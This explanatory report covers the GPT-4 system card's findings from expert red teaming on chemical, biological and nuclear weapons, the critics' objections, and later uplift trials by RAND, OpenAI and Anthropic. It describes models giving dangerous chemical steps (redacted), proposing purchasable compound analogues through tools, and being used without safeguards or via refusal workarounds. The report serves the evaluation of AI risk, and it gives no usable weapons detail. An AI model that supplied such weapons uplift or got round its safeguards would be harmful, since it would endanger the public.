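# The GPT-4 system card's findings on weapons proliferation, their critics, and the controlled studies that followed

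## What OpenAI's experts reported about GPT-4 and weapons

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable AI model. The company reported that outside experts had found the model could shorten some of the research involved in building chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Critics replied that OpenAI had published examples and impressions that did not show how much the model added to what a search engine already offers.

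GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI published the experts' findings in the *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card is a developer's report on a released model's risks, tests and safeguards. The findings came from expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for harmful abilities, choosing their own questions and judging the answers. This method produces professional judgements, which may be very good, but usually no score.

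Much of what the experts asked about is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may want the same fact about a pathogen. Some of these facts are also information hazards, meaning that publishing them could cause harm even though they are true. This largely explains why OpenAI printed so few examples in the card's weapons section. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with the weapons testing, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had aimed at "informing good-faith readers without informing bad actors" (Gaulkin, 2023, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists).

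Uplift, a term central to the dispute, is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. A model can contain a great deal of knowledge about weapons and still provide no uplift if users could quickly find the same information by searching.

### How the testing worked

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. It engaged more than 50 across all fields, including law, education, healthcare, economics, disinformation and cybersecurity as well as chemistry, biorisk and nuclear risks. OpenAI thanked 41 testers by name but did not say how many of them had worked on weapons. Gaulkin learned that the group included people with expertise in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads.

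The testers used several versions of the model, including GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had few safeguards, and precursors of GPT-4-launch. OpenAI released GPT-4-launch to the public in March 2023, after training it to refuse many harmful requests. The card's discussion of risks often refers to GPT-4-early, so much of what follows concerns a model that ordinary users never had. The findings are still relevant because OpenAI warned that refusal training changes a model's behaviour while the underlying capabilities "remain latent".

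*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), published in the Financial Times, is the fullest account of the testers' working conditions and draws on interviews with more than a dozen of them. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If that range holds for all 50 or so testers, the whole exercise took roughly 500 to 2,000 hours, but the share spent on weapons is unknown. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who looked at military uses, told Gaulkin that she spent about ten hours testing the model directly, mostly in its "non-safety" version.

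Testing went in rounds, in which an expert reported a harmful answer, OpenAI worked on the problem, and the expert tried again. Sifted described this cycle through the experience of Paul Röttger, a tester who focused on hateful and violent content. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card as an appendix, gives an example from chemistry. An expert asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home. The early model gave steps, which OpenAI redacted in the report, and the launch model refused. In the meantime, OpenAI had collected extra training data to improve refusals of this kind of request.

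Having testers look for bad answers is a sensible way to find and fix faults. It is much less suited to measuring uplift, because a tester succeeds by finding one bad answer, even if the same answer is on the first page of search results. OpenAI also built automated tests that counted how often the model produced hate speech, self-harm advice or illicit advice, but it gave no counts in the section on weapons.

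### The findings on weapons

Section 2.6 of the card covers weapons proliferation. OpenAI used NATO's definition, which covers attempts by states or anyone else to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport or transfer nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons, along with their means of delivery and related materials. Testers examined whether GPT-4 could supply the information someone would need to develop, acquire or disperse any of these four types of weapon. That information includes logistics as well as science, and some of the more concrete findings are about logistics.

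The system card comes closest to claiming uplift when it compares GPT-4 with search engines. Testers chose a set of questions, researched them with both GPT-4 and traditional search engines, and finished sooner with GPT-4. OpenAI reported that this saved "several hours" in some cases, with no loss of accuracy. It concluded that a key driver of risk was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information and combine it in a form non-experts can understand.

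The claim concerns the time it takes to find information that is already public. OpenAI did not publish how many cases "some cases" meant, how many questions and testers the comparison included, how long each search took or how anyone checked the answers for accuracy. Gaulkin wrote that no one had rigorously tested GPT-4's speed against other methods, a complaint that critics later developed at length.

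It is also hard to know how much saving a few hours matters. A few hours is close to nothing compared with months of laboratory work, but it might matter a good deal to somebody who would otherwise have given up after a frustrating evening of searching. OpenAI had that kind of person in mind when it judged the model's information most likely to be useful to individuals and non-state actors without formal scientific training. But the people running the searches were specialists, who know what to ask and can immediately recognize a wrong answer. Applying their experience to novices is an inference, and the card contains no test of it.

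OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could give general information on common routes to such weapons, including past successful attempts. It could suggest vulnerable public targets, describe the usual security measures around dual-use materials, and name the basic components of a device for spreading radioactive material. It could identify mutations that change how readily a pathogen causes disease. It "readily re-engineered" some biochemical compounds that were public online, including some that could harm individuals or whole populations. OpenAI did not explain what the re-engineering involved or how close any of these answers came to something a person could act on.

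Testers also found that GPT-4 could critique a user's plan for obtaining materials. It produced useful information about equipment, facilities to rent, and companies that could help in building a weapon, including companies more likely to violate American export restrictions. A search engine returns pages and leaves the user to judge the plan, whereas a model that critiques the plan does part of an adviser's job. A comparison of search times would miss most of that difference. OpenAI did not say how good the advice was, only that threat actors "may benefit" from it.

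The same section also reports that many of the model's answers were too vague to use or proposed impractical solutions. Others contained factual errors that OpenAI judged could sabotage or delay anyone who relied on them. For instance, the model repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. Longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and requests for multi-step instructions, whether for a radiological device or a biochemical compound, were especially likely to produce vague or wrong answers. The testers also failed to get the model to engineer new biochemical substances.

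These weaknesses are compatible with the search comparison if the quick, accurate answers were mostly short facts and the bad answers were mostly long procedures. They are harder to reconcile with the claim about who benefits. OpenAI noted that inaccurate answers often looked persuasive, and elsewhere in the card it warned that users have trouble spotting mistakes in fields where they lack expertise. So the untrained people who stand to gain most from a plain-language summary are also the least able to notice a wrong step in it.

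OpenAI described information as only one of the "ingredients" of proliferation. A would-be proliferator also needs laboratory equipment and dual-use items, which are often hard to get because of export controls and special licences. OpenAI therefore called access to GPT-4 "an insufficient condition for proliferation". Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security think tank, told Gaulkin that he was glad to see this stated. The model did not seem to him to provide the scientific steps needed to develop an agent, optimise it and find a way to distribute it once a person has the materials.

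The section gives only one worked example, in which a user asks where to find the published genetic sequences of a known toxin and GPT-4-launch names a public scientific database. OpenAI added that the information was available online and not specific enough to recreate a dual-use substance. The example is very weak evidence of danger, which is presumably why OpenAI was willing to publish it.

### The chemistry demonstration and the nerve agent

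Section 2.6 mostly describes a model answering questions. In section 2.10, OpenAI describes a test in which a tester connected GPT-4 to outside tools and let it act on their results. The tools searched the scientific literature and the web, looked up molecules, proposed modified versions of a compound and checked whether a commercial supplier sold them. The tester gave the system a leukaemia drug and asked for a compound with similar properties that was available to buy, and the system found some.

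The drug was benign, but OpenAI wrote that the same procedure "could be replicated to find alternatives to dangerous compounds". This is plausible, since the procedure doesn't require the starting compound to be a medicine. However, the system card doesn't report a test with a dangerous compound.

The tester also tried to buy one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not say whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher, made a processing mistake or had some other reason. It concluded only that purchases meet "some friction" in some cases, and a single purchase by an academic can't support a much stronger claim.

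OpenAI did not name this tester, but the set-up closely resembles one that Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, described to the Financial Times a month after the release. White had been using early versions of GPT-4 since September 2022, according to the university. He said he had used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, with plug-ins that gave it access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The article described the result as "an entirely new nerve agent" and said the chatbot had also found a place to make it. White thought the model would let everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately, but he also saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry".

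This account seems at first to contradict section 2.6, where OpenAI reported that testers "could not successfully compel the model to engineer new biochemical substances".

The card and White's account could be reconciled in several ways. "Suggest" and "engineer" may describe different achievements. A model can propose a structure that appears in no database without anyone knowing whether the substance is stable, toxic or possible to make, and Murgia did not report that anyone had made or tested this one. Or it may be that section 2.6 concerns the model alone and White's result depended on the plug-ins. The tools probably explain much of the mismatch, since White's account has a lot in common with section 2.10. The sentence in the card may also refer to other testers, other versions of the model, or biological rather than chemical work. Neither OpenAI, in the card, nor Murgia addressed the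 mismatch, and what they published in 2023 is not enough to explain it.

White's claim is the most alarming that any of the testers made in public. The search comparison is about finding existing information faster, whereas a model that proposes a new and workable nerve agent would be doing something no search engine does. The public evidence that GPT-4 did this is White's own description in a newspaper. Murgia added that the testers' findings had allowed OpenAI to keep such results out of the version it released. OpenAI was more guarded, writing that its safeguards made bad behaviour harder to bring about but still possible.

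### OpenAI's own caveats

OpenAI said the examples throughout the card were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns and were not "zero-shot", meaning produced without first showing the model examples of the task. They show that the model could produce a certain kind of answer, but they don't show how often it did. OpenAI described the red teaming as useful for learning about a new model but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". It also acknowledged that its testers were mainly people with higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced which risks they looked for.

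The red team assessed what GPT-4 could do and did not set out to estimate how likely anyone was to use it to develop an unconventional weapon. The system card therefore does not show that GPT-4 made an attack more likely.

The testers' accounts also differed. Kahn told Gaulkin that she had looked for anything that made the system "a lot more dangerous than, say, Google". She found the detailed, procedural answers a little novel but did not think the model "was that scary". Two weeks later Murgia quoted her as saying that she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to" on cyberattacks against military systems. The two remarks are more or less consistent, but read separately they would give rather different impressions of what Kahn had found.

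Another tester, Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Marketplace that this kind of testing needed to go further (*GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*). OpenAI's system card also called for more robust evaluations and "more concrete measurements". Less than a year later, as Semafor reported, OpenAI published its own experiment on whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack.

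## Why critics found the evidence too weak

Critics raised four main objections to evidence of this kind. OpenAI gave no numbers for its comparison with search engines. Examples that testers choose can show what a model can do, but not how often it does it or whether it helps anyone. Outsiders could not check the findings. Finally, information is only one of the things a weapon-maker needs. A few people made these points about the GPT-4 system card within weeks of its release. More detailed versions came later from writers mainly concerned with open models, which anyone can download and alter.

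Most of the early comments on the card appeared in Gaulkin's article, and the people he interviewed had mixed views. Kahn, the tester who had not found the model "that scary", thought the testing was worthwhile but little more than exploratory. John Burden, who studies the evaluation of AI systems at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had signed an open letter calling for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. He also praised the card, saying he couldn't think of another real system whose developer had given "actual paragraphs" to this sort of danger. Lim mainly approved of the card's caveats.

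### The comparison without numbers

This objection is the most serious, because the search comparison is the card's only direct evidence of uplift, but critics sometimes overstate it. OpenAI did use a baseline, meaning what people can do with existing resources, usually the internet without an LLM. However, the card doesn't give enough detail for a reader to attribute the time saved to the model.

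A tester who researches a question with a search engine before putting it to GPT-4 already knows roughly what a right answer looks like, so she will stop sooner when using GPT-4. The opposite order gives the search engine the advantage. OpenAI did not report the order, or whether the same people used both. The testers also chose the questions, and could easily have unintentionally favoured ones that suit a chatbot.

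The usual remedy is a controlled uplift study, an experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without a model and compares their results. With enough participants, random assignment evens out differences in skill between the groups. Each person does a task only once, and graders can score the answers without knowing which group wrote them. A company can publish the results without printing any dangerous answers.

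The card contains some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI's testers were bound to find the model dangerous. In cybersecurity, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting vulnerabilities or moving through networks. The company also published figures where it had them, reporting that GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on one test of avoiding invented facts and 29 points higher on another. It gave no figure for weapons, which suggests that the comparison with search was fairly informal.

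### What an example can show

An alarming answer may be rare, and it may not help the person who gets it. OpenAI had already admitted that it cherry-picked its examples, so the criticism on this point applies more to people who cited the card than to the card itself.

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked the references on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy paper by Seger and colleagues. The paper cited the system card's remark about re-engineered compounds to support the claim that AI models could reduce the expertise needed to make dangerous pathogens. 1a3orn replied that the compounds were already public, so the remark was, if anything, evidence that GPT-4 posed no threat beyond that of the internet.

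That overstates the opposite case. The starting compounds were public, but OpenAI did not say whether the altered versions were, so its sentence is too vague to support either reading.

1a3orn made a stronger case about the chemistry demonstration, in which a tester connected GPT-4 to search and purchasing tools. The demonstration should be judged by how much the model shortens the work for someone already able to build such a system, and 1a3orn thought the model very unlikely to make a relevant difference. The card reports no attempt to do the same job with the tools alone, so readers cannot tell what GPT-4 contributed. However, an expert who builds such a system can give it to people who could not have built it, so the skill required is less of a barrier than it seems.

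### Findings that outsiders could not check

Shoker's concern about informing bad actors is a good reason to withhold the model's answers, but not the number of questions, the time each search took or how testers judged accuracy, because those details wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

Burden told Gaulkin that internal testing can put pressure on organisations to "shove things under the rug", even when they mean well. There is no sign that OpenAI did this with the weapons findings, but readers of the card cannot rule it out. They also cannot rule out the opposite error, that testers overestimated how useful an answer was.

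OpenAI is not alone in withholding evidence. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote that researchers in the field commonly hold evidence they consider too dangerous to share. The employee conceded that someone who has misinterpreted a secret example "is still wrong". 1a3orn answered that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach" and should pay trusted opponents to work with it. OpenAI proposed no law in its weapons section, so it owed its readers less than that, but it would still have been sensible to give a few sceptics access to the full results.

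*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of company practice and research, found that red-teaming exercises often had a vague purpose and varied in what they reported. It concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". OpenAI had explicitly said in the card that its red teaming was not comprehensive, but the criticism about reporting does apply to the card. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) later acknowledged similar limits, describing red teaming as "not a panacea" and recommending that its findings be turned into repeatable evaluations where possible. It also warns that red teaming can create information hazards, which call for strict control over who sees the results.

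### Information as one ingredient

OpenAI made this point itself, so it is less an objection to the card than to drawing alarming conclusions from it. Burden told Gaulkin that he was not sure research was the biggest obstacle to acquiring such weapons, although he found it worrying that GPT-4 could cut research time. Kahn did not expect the model on its own to make it dramatically easier to get around export controls or obtain privileged knowledge. Both were more concerned about what might happen once people modified such models or connected them to other systems.

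1a3orn generalized this idea into the "Blocker Principle", under which anyone who claims that LLMs add to the danger should show that missing information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. If other obstacles account for 99.9% of the difficulty, a model that supplies all the information removes only 0.1% of it.

This arithmetic adds difficulties together like hours of work, but they may multiply instead. A hypothetical group might have a one in ten chance of getting the science right and, independently, a one in a hundred chance of managing everything else, so its chance of success would be one in a thousand. A model that made the science certain would raise this to one in a hundred, which is still small but ten times higher, even though the science was the easier part. The importance of information therefore depends on how weapons projects fail, and the card has no evidence about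 that.

A lack of knowledge may have contributed to the failure of at least one biological weapons programme, that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, cited a hypothesis that the programme's lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood something basic about the agent he was working on. Sandbrink argued that LLMs might prevent such mistakes because they can combine sources, adapt an explanation to the reader and raise points the reader did not know to ask about. However, he called it an "open question" whether LLMs taught such subjects better than a search engine. A correct explanation also does not supply tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing.

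### The same gap in academic research

Two academic exercises soon had the same problem. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named several candidate viruses and gave general guidance on how to obtain them. The researchers concluded from this that LLMs would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

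The evidence was weak for such a large conclusion. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that this was a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records, and they relied on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. The students could use search engines on their own devices, but no group used search engines alone.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues made a more elaborate attempt in October 2023. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) describes a hackathon in which 17 participants, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, posed as bioterrorists and tried to learn how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. Each used two versions of Meta's open model Llama 2, the standard one and one without its safeguards. The standard version nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always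 tried to answer them.

Nobody obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, although one participant came very close. Participants also lost a good deal of time to facts and references that the models had invented. All but one found the altered version much more helpful, which is useful evidence about the effect of removing a model's safeguards. But the study did not measure what either version adds to what people can already find on the internet, because participants could search the web throughout and there was again no internet-only group.

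1a3orn criticised both papers for this omission, citing a "Principle of Substitution" under which evidence of danger should show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere. Gopal and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that LLMs made the information easier to understand and quicker to assess, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior", but did not claim that the information was unattainable without LLMs.

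1a3orn responded with a parody set in a world where good internet search arrived only in 2020. Researchers there could have written the same paragraph about Google and printed journals, and few readers would have concluded that governments should outlaw search engines. The parody is an effective argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that the extra ease is harmless. Search engines did make research easier than it had been in a library, and someone in that world could have run an experiment to measure how much easier.

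In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, one of the hackathon paper's authors called some of the criticism justified. The SecureBio employee agreed that none of the papers showed current models increasing the risk, and wanted to see the hackathon repeated with a control group that had no LLM. 1a3orn also charged that the foundation Open Philanthropy may have paid for research designed to support restrictions on open models. That charge met more resistance, but the lack of a control group weakens the evidence whatever the funder's motives.

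A better defence of the early work is that a warning can be useful before anybody can measure the risk. A developer with a release date may not have time for a large trial, and a specialist's unease after 20 hours with a model is a reasonable basis for delaying the release or testing further. Gopal and colleagues also said explicitly that their main concern was future models, and that current ones had arguably not reached the point where open access does more harm than good. On this view, the card was useful because OpenAI and others could learn from it where to look for risks. But a warning of this kind mostly justifies more measurement. Soice and colleagues had good reason to ask for outside experts to evaluate new models before release, but the hackathon paper's proposal to make developers liable for catastrophes needed stronger evidence than a study of 17 people with no baseline.

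### Marginal risk, and how the card measures up

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out what a fuller case would contain. They focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what exists without it. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then assesses the existing risk and the defences already in place. Only then can the analyst judge the evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

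Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including the hackathon paper. They did not assess the GPT-4 card, which concerns a closed model and came out almost a year before their paper. The steps are still fairly easy to apply to the card, with web search as the baseline. In the table, the card's ratings are inferred from its text, and the hackathon paper's ratings come from Kapoor and colleagues.

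| Step | GPT-4 system card on weapons | Gopal and colleagues, as rated by Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Partial: four weapon types and untrained users, but no specific attack or level of resources | Clear |
| Existing risk | Absent: no account of how likely an attack is without GPT-4 | Absent |
| Existing defences | Partial: export controls and licences, but not how well they work | Partial |
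| Evidence of added risk | Partial: time saved against search engines, without counts or a control group | Absent |
| Ease of new defences | Partial: refusal training and monitoring, but no success rate for weapons requests | Absent |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Partial: frank about limited testing, but no defence of the step from specialists to novices | Absent |

The card does somewhat better than the academic paper, chiefly because OpenAI's testers at least tried search engines. Its most serious gap, in the second row, is that it doesn't establish how likely an attack already is or what usually stops one. Nobody can convert a saving of several hours into an increase in risk without some idea of both.

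Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it can't establish on its own that the risk has gone up. They also acknowledged that their framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. Expert red teaming is one of the few ways to look for such dangers, so it is worth doing even when it produces no score.

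The complaint about baselines has persisted. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and other models. It also cautions that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm an open model could do later, since users can modify it. The choice of baseline also matters, because if evaluators compare each new model only with the one before it, every release may appear to add little even as the models' total advantage over the internet of 2022 keeps growing.

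## Controlled trials of attack planning

In January 2024 OpenAI and RAND, an American research organisation, each published a trial with an internet-only control group, which the earlier studies lacked. In RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest listed the GPT-4 system card among the concerns and disagreements behind their work, and said they wanted to move from "anecdotal evaluations" to systematic ones. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* cites the card as evidence that GPT-4 can provide information relevant to biological weapons, but adds that it is unclear whether models make such information easier to get than the internet does. OpenAI named RAND's trial as the only existing data point on that question, so it evidently did not count the search comparison in its own card.

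The card was one of several reasons for these studies. Mouton and colleagues also cited Sandbrink's paper, the MIT classroom exercise and Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They presented their work as supporting President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required companies to test whether their most advanced models could help produce biological or nuclear weapons. The order can't have prompted their study, because RAND's teams had been using the models since at least August. OpenAI was also implementing its new Preparedness Framework, a company policy on catastrophic risks.

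### RAND's teams

RAND described its study design in an interim report in October 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers planning a large biological attack. Ideally, each team had a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with LLMs. The attackers in the four scenarios were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two had the internet plus one of two unnamed models, which RAND called LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an operational plan.

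Eight judges, four from biology and four from security, scored the plans from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). They scored alone, met for two days to discuss their differences, and then gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues combined the scores for biological and operational feasibility into a "viability" score using the geometric mean, the square root of their product. One team with LLM A scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability score of 2.37, below the ordinary average of 2.88. The lower figure is sensible because a clever operation is not much of a threat if the biology behind it is wrong.

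| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with an LLM averaged 3.30, slightly below the internet-only teams' 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.64, against the usual threshold of 0.05). If LLM access had no effect, ordinary variation between teams would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The judges did not consider any plan from either group workable.

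RAND concluded that attack planning was "beyond the capability frontier" of the LLMs available in summer 2023, which is somewhat stronger than its results support. Mouton and colleagues reported a t-value of −0.49, which is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.45 points. With 12 teams, this gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with an LLM to 0.8 points better. (The interval is this report's calculation from RAND's rounded figures.) The trial is therefore decent evidence against a gain of two or three points from these models. It can't exclude a gain of three-quarters of a point, which would have raised the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to about 4.3, still far from workable.

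A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could detect a change of about one point, and that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. The one-point figure slightly overstates the study's power, because a true gain of exactly one point would be right at the threshold of significance, and a trial this size would miss it about half the time. RAND acknowledged in the same report that its results "could not disprove the existence of risk".

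Three extra teams all had a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15. The third team was expert at getting around models' refusals and had the highest score, 5.24, although only four judges scored its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered most other scores. RAND attributed this team's success to diligent reading of academic papers, not to the model. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had an LLM. But no inexperienced team worked without a model, so the trial did not test the card's claim that untrained people have the most to gain.

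RAND tested models with their safeguards on, whereas many of the card's findings concerned GPT-4-early. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users often went back to Google. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The null result may therefore partly reflect the models' refusals rather than gaps in their knowledge. One team said that LLM A "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the published literature, which is roughly what OpenAI had claimed for GPT-4. A team with seven weeks to write a plan could save several hours of searching without producing a better plan.

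### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Each person worked alone and completed five tasks covering the stages of an attack, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent so that nobody would learn a complete route to a weapon. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, and the students used the standard version. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

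With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for experts and by 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, although OpenAI cautioned that this might only be because people write more down when they have a chatbot. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift".

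Such corrections guard against the false positives that come from running many tests. With 50 tests and a threshold of 0.05, two or three should come out significant even if there is no real effect. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, which makes 50 comparisons. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50, a result needed a P-value below 0.001 to be significant. In a footnote, OpenAI said the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction. It did not say whether this referred to the experts, the students or both.

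Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought this footnote undermined the headline finding. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is for studies that search many comparisons for a significant result, while this study had one obvious question, whether an LLM makes people more accurate. He is mostly right. However, OpenAI listed five measures without saying that it had chosen accuracy in advance as the main one, and picking total accuracy after seeing the data would be a mild form of such searching. Marcus proposed a better solution, a larger trial with experts and a single preregistered test.

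Some of his other arguments are weaker. Marcus pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results are not independent, because the same people did all five tasks. If the more able experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task. He also noted that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, against one of the 25 without it. Even if the model made no difference, at least four of the five high scorers would be in the GPT-4 group about one time in six, and Marcus had picked the task with the most striking result.

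His stronger argument was that failing to find a significant effect does not prove there is none. OpenAI made nearly the same point, noting that standard statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms, while for an early warning system, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an item in deeplearning.ai's newsletter, took the opposite view of the same data, calling the added risk "negligible" and the study "a welcome antidote" to alarmism. This treats a non-significant gain as no gain, which is the mistake Marcus warned against. A better case for calm would start from the size of the effect, which was less than one point on a ten-point scale even for experts with an unrestricted model. OpenAI also found that dangerous instructions were easier to find online than it had expected, and suggested that a lack of laboratory access and expertise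 was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information.

Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought both trials had been oversold. He pointed out that RAND tested planning and OpenAI tested access to information, and that neither tested whether anyone could make a weapon. He also criticised OpenAI's scoring, under which a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. A nearly complete answer could therefore score much like an empty one, which probably made the scores noisier and a real effect harder to detect. Walsh was wrong to say that OpenAI used just one threat scenario, since its five tasks involved different agents and processes.

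The study does not show who benefits most from GPT-4. Experts gained more than students, which seems to contradict the card's suggestion that the model would be most useful to people without scientific training. But the experts had a version that did not refuse requests, while students with the standard version spent a good deal of time trying to get round its safeguards. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 brought them up to the level of experts using only the internet.

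OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time, whereas its system card had reported savings of "several hours" in some cases. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes on average, too short for anyone to save several hours. The result does count against a large proportional saving, since a halving of the time should have been visible with this many people. But even that is uncertain, because OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, according to Walsh, which gave them little incentive to finish early.

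### Trials of newer models

The trials by RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023, and later evidence looks different. In May 2025 Anthropic published a planning trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4, then its newest model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

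The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. On the same grading scheme, the uplift was 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, and 1.53 times for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. All the participants still made at least one critical error.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was therefore just inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Anthropic's policy requires this standard of protection, AI Safety Level 3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons of this kind and use them. Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 needed the standard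 and was applying it as a precaution. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* says the policy allows this. The safeguards include automated filters that check requests and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous content.

Anthropic also based its decision on expert red teaming and automated tests. It was right not to put much weight on the difference between 2.53 and 2.8. Anthropic reported both averages with a range of plus or minus 13 percentage points, but didn't say what kind of range this was. The extremes of the two ranges give an uplift of anywhere from about 1.3 to more than 6 times. The trial had too few people for a result near the threshold to show which side of it a model is on.

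Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these results as an important update to RAND's null result, because models had improved so much. Better models probably explain part of the difference, and the rise from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 supports this. But RAND's teams faced refusals, while Anthropic's participants did not. RAND's teams also had seven weeks to do their own research, and a model may help more when people have only two days, as Anthropic's participants did. Nobody can say how much of the change comes from the models without a trial of an old and a new model under the same conditions.

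Ho and Berg (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, criticised how little Anthropic had disclosed in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic kept the grading scheme secret and did not explain how it chose the thresholds. With a control score of 25%, a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%, and readers could not tell whether the scale went that high. As with the GPT-4 card, fear of information hazards can't explain every such omission. Ho and Berg also objected that a written test does not measure physical skill or access to a laboratory. Even so, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting the safeguards, because the evidence made the danger plausible without establishing it. This seems right, since taking a precaution requires less evidence than claiming that novices can now build weapons.

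Their criticisms were possible only because Anthropic had published a trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven leading AI companies in a table and lists such a trial only for Anthropic. The table evidently leaves out older work, including OpenAI's 2024 study and a trial for Meta's Llama 3 that Ho and Berg mention.

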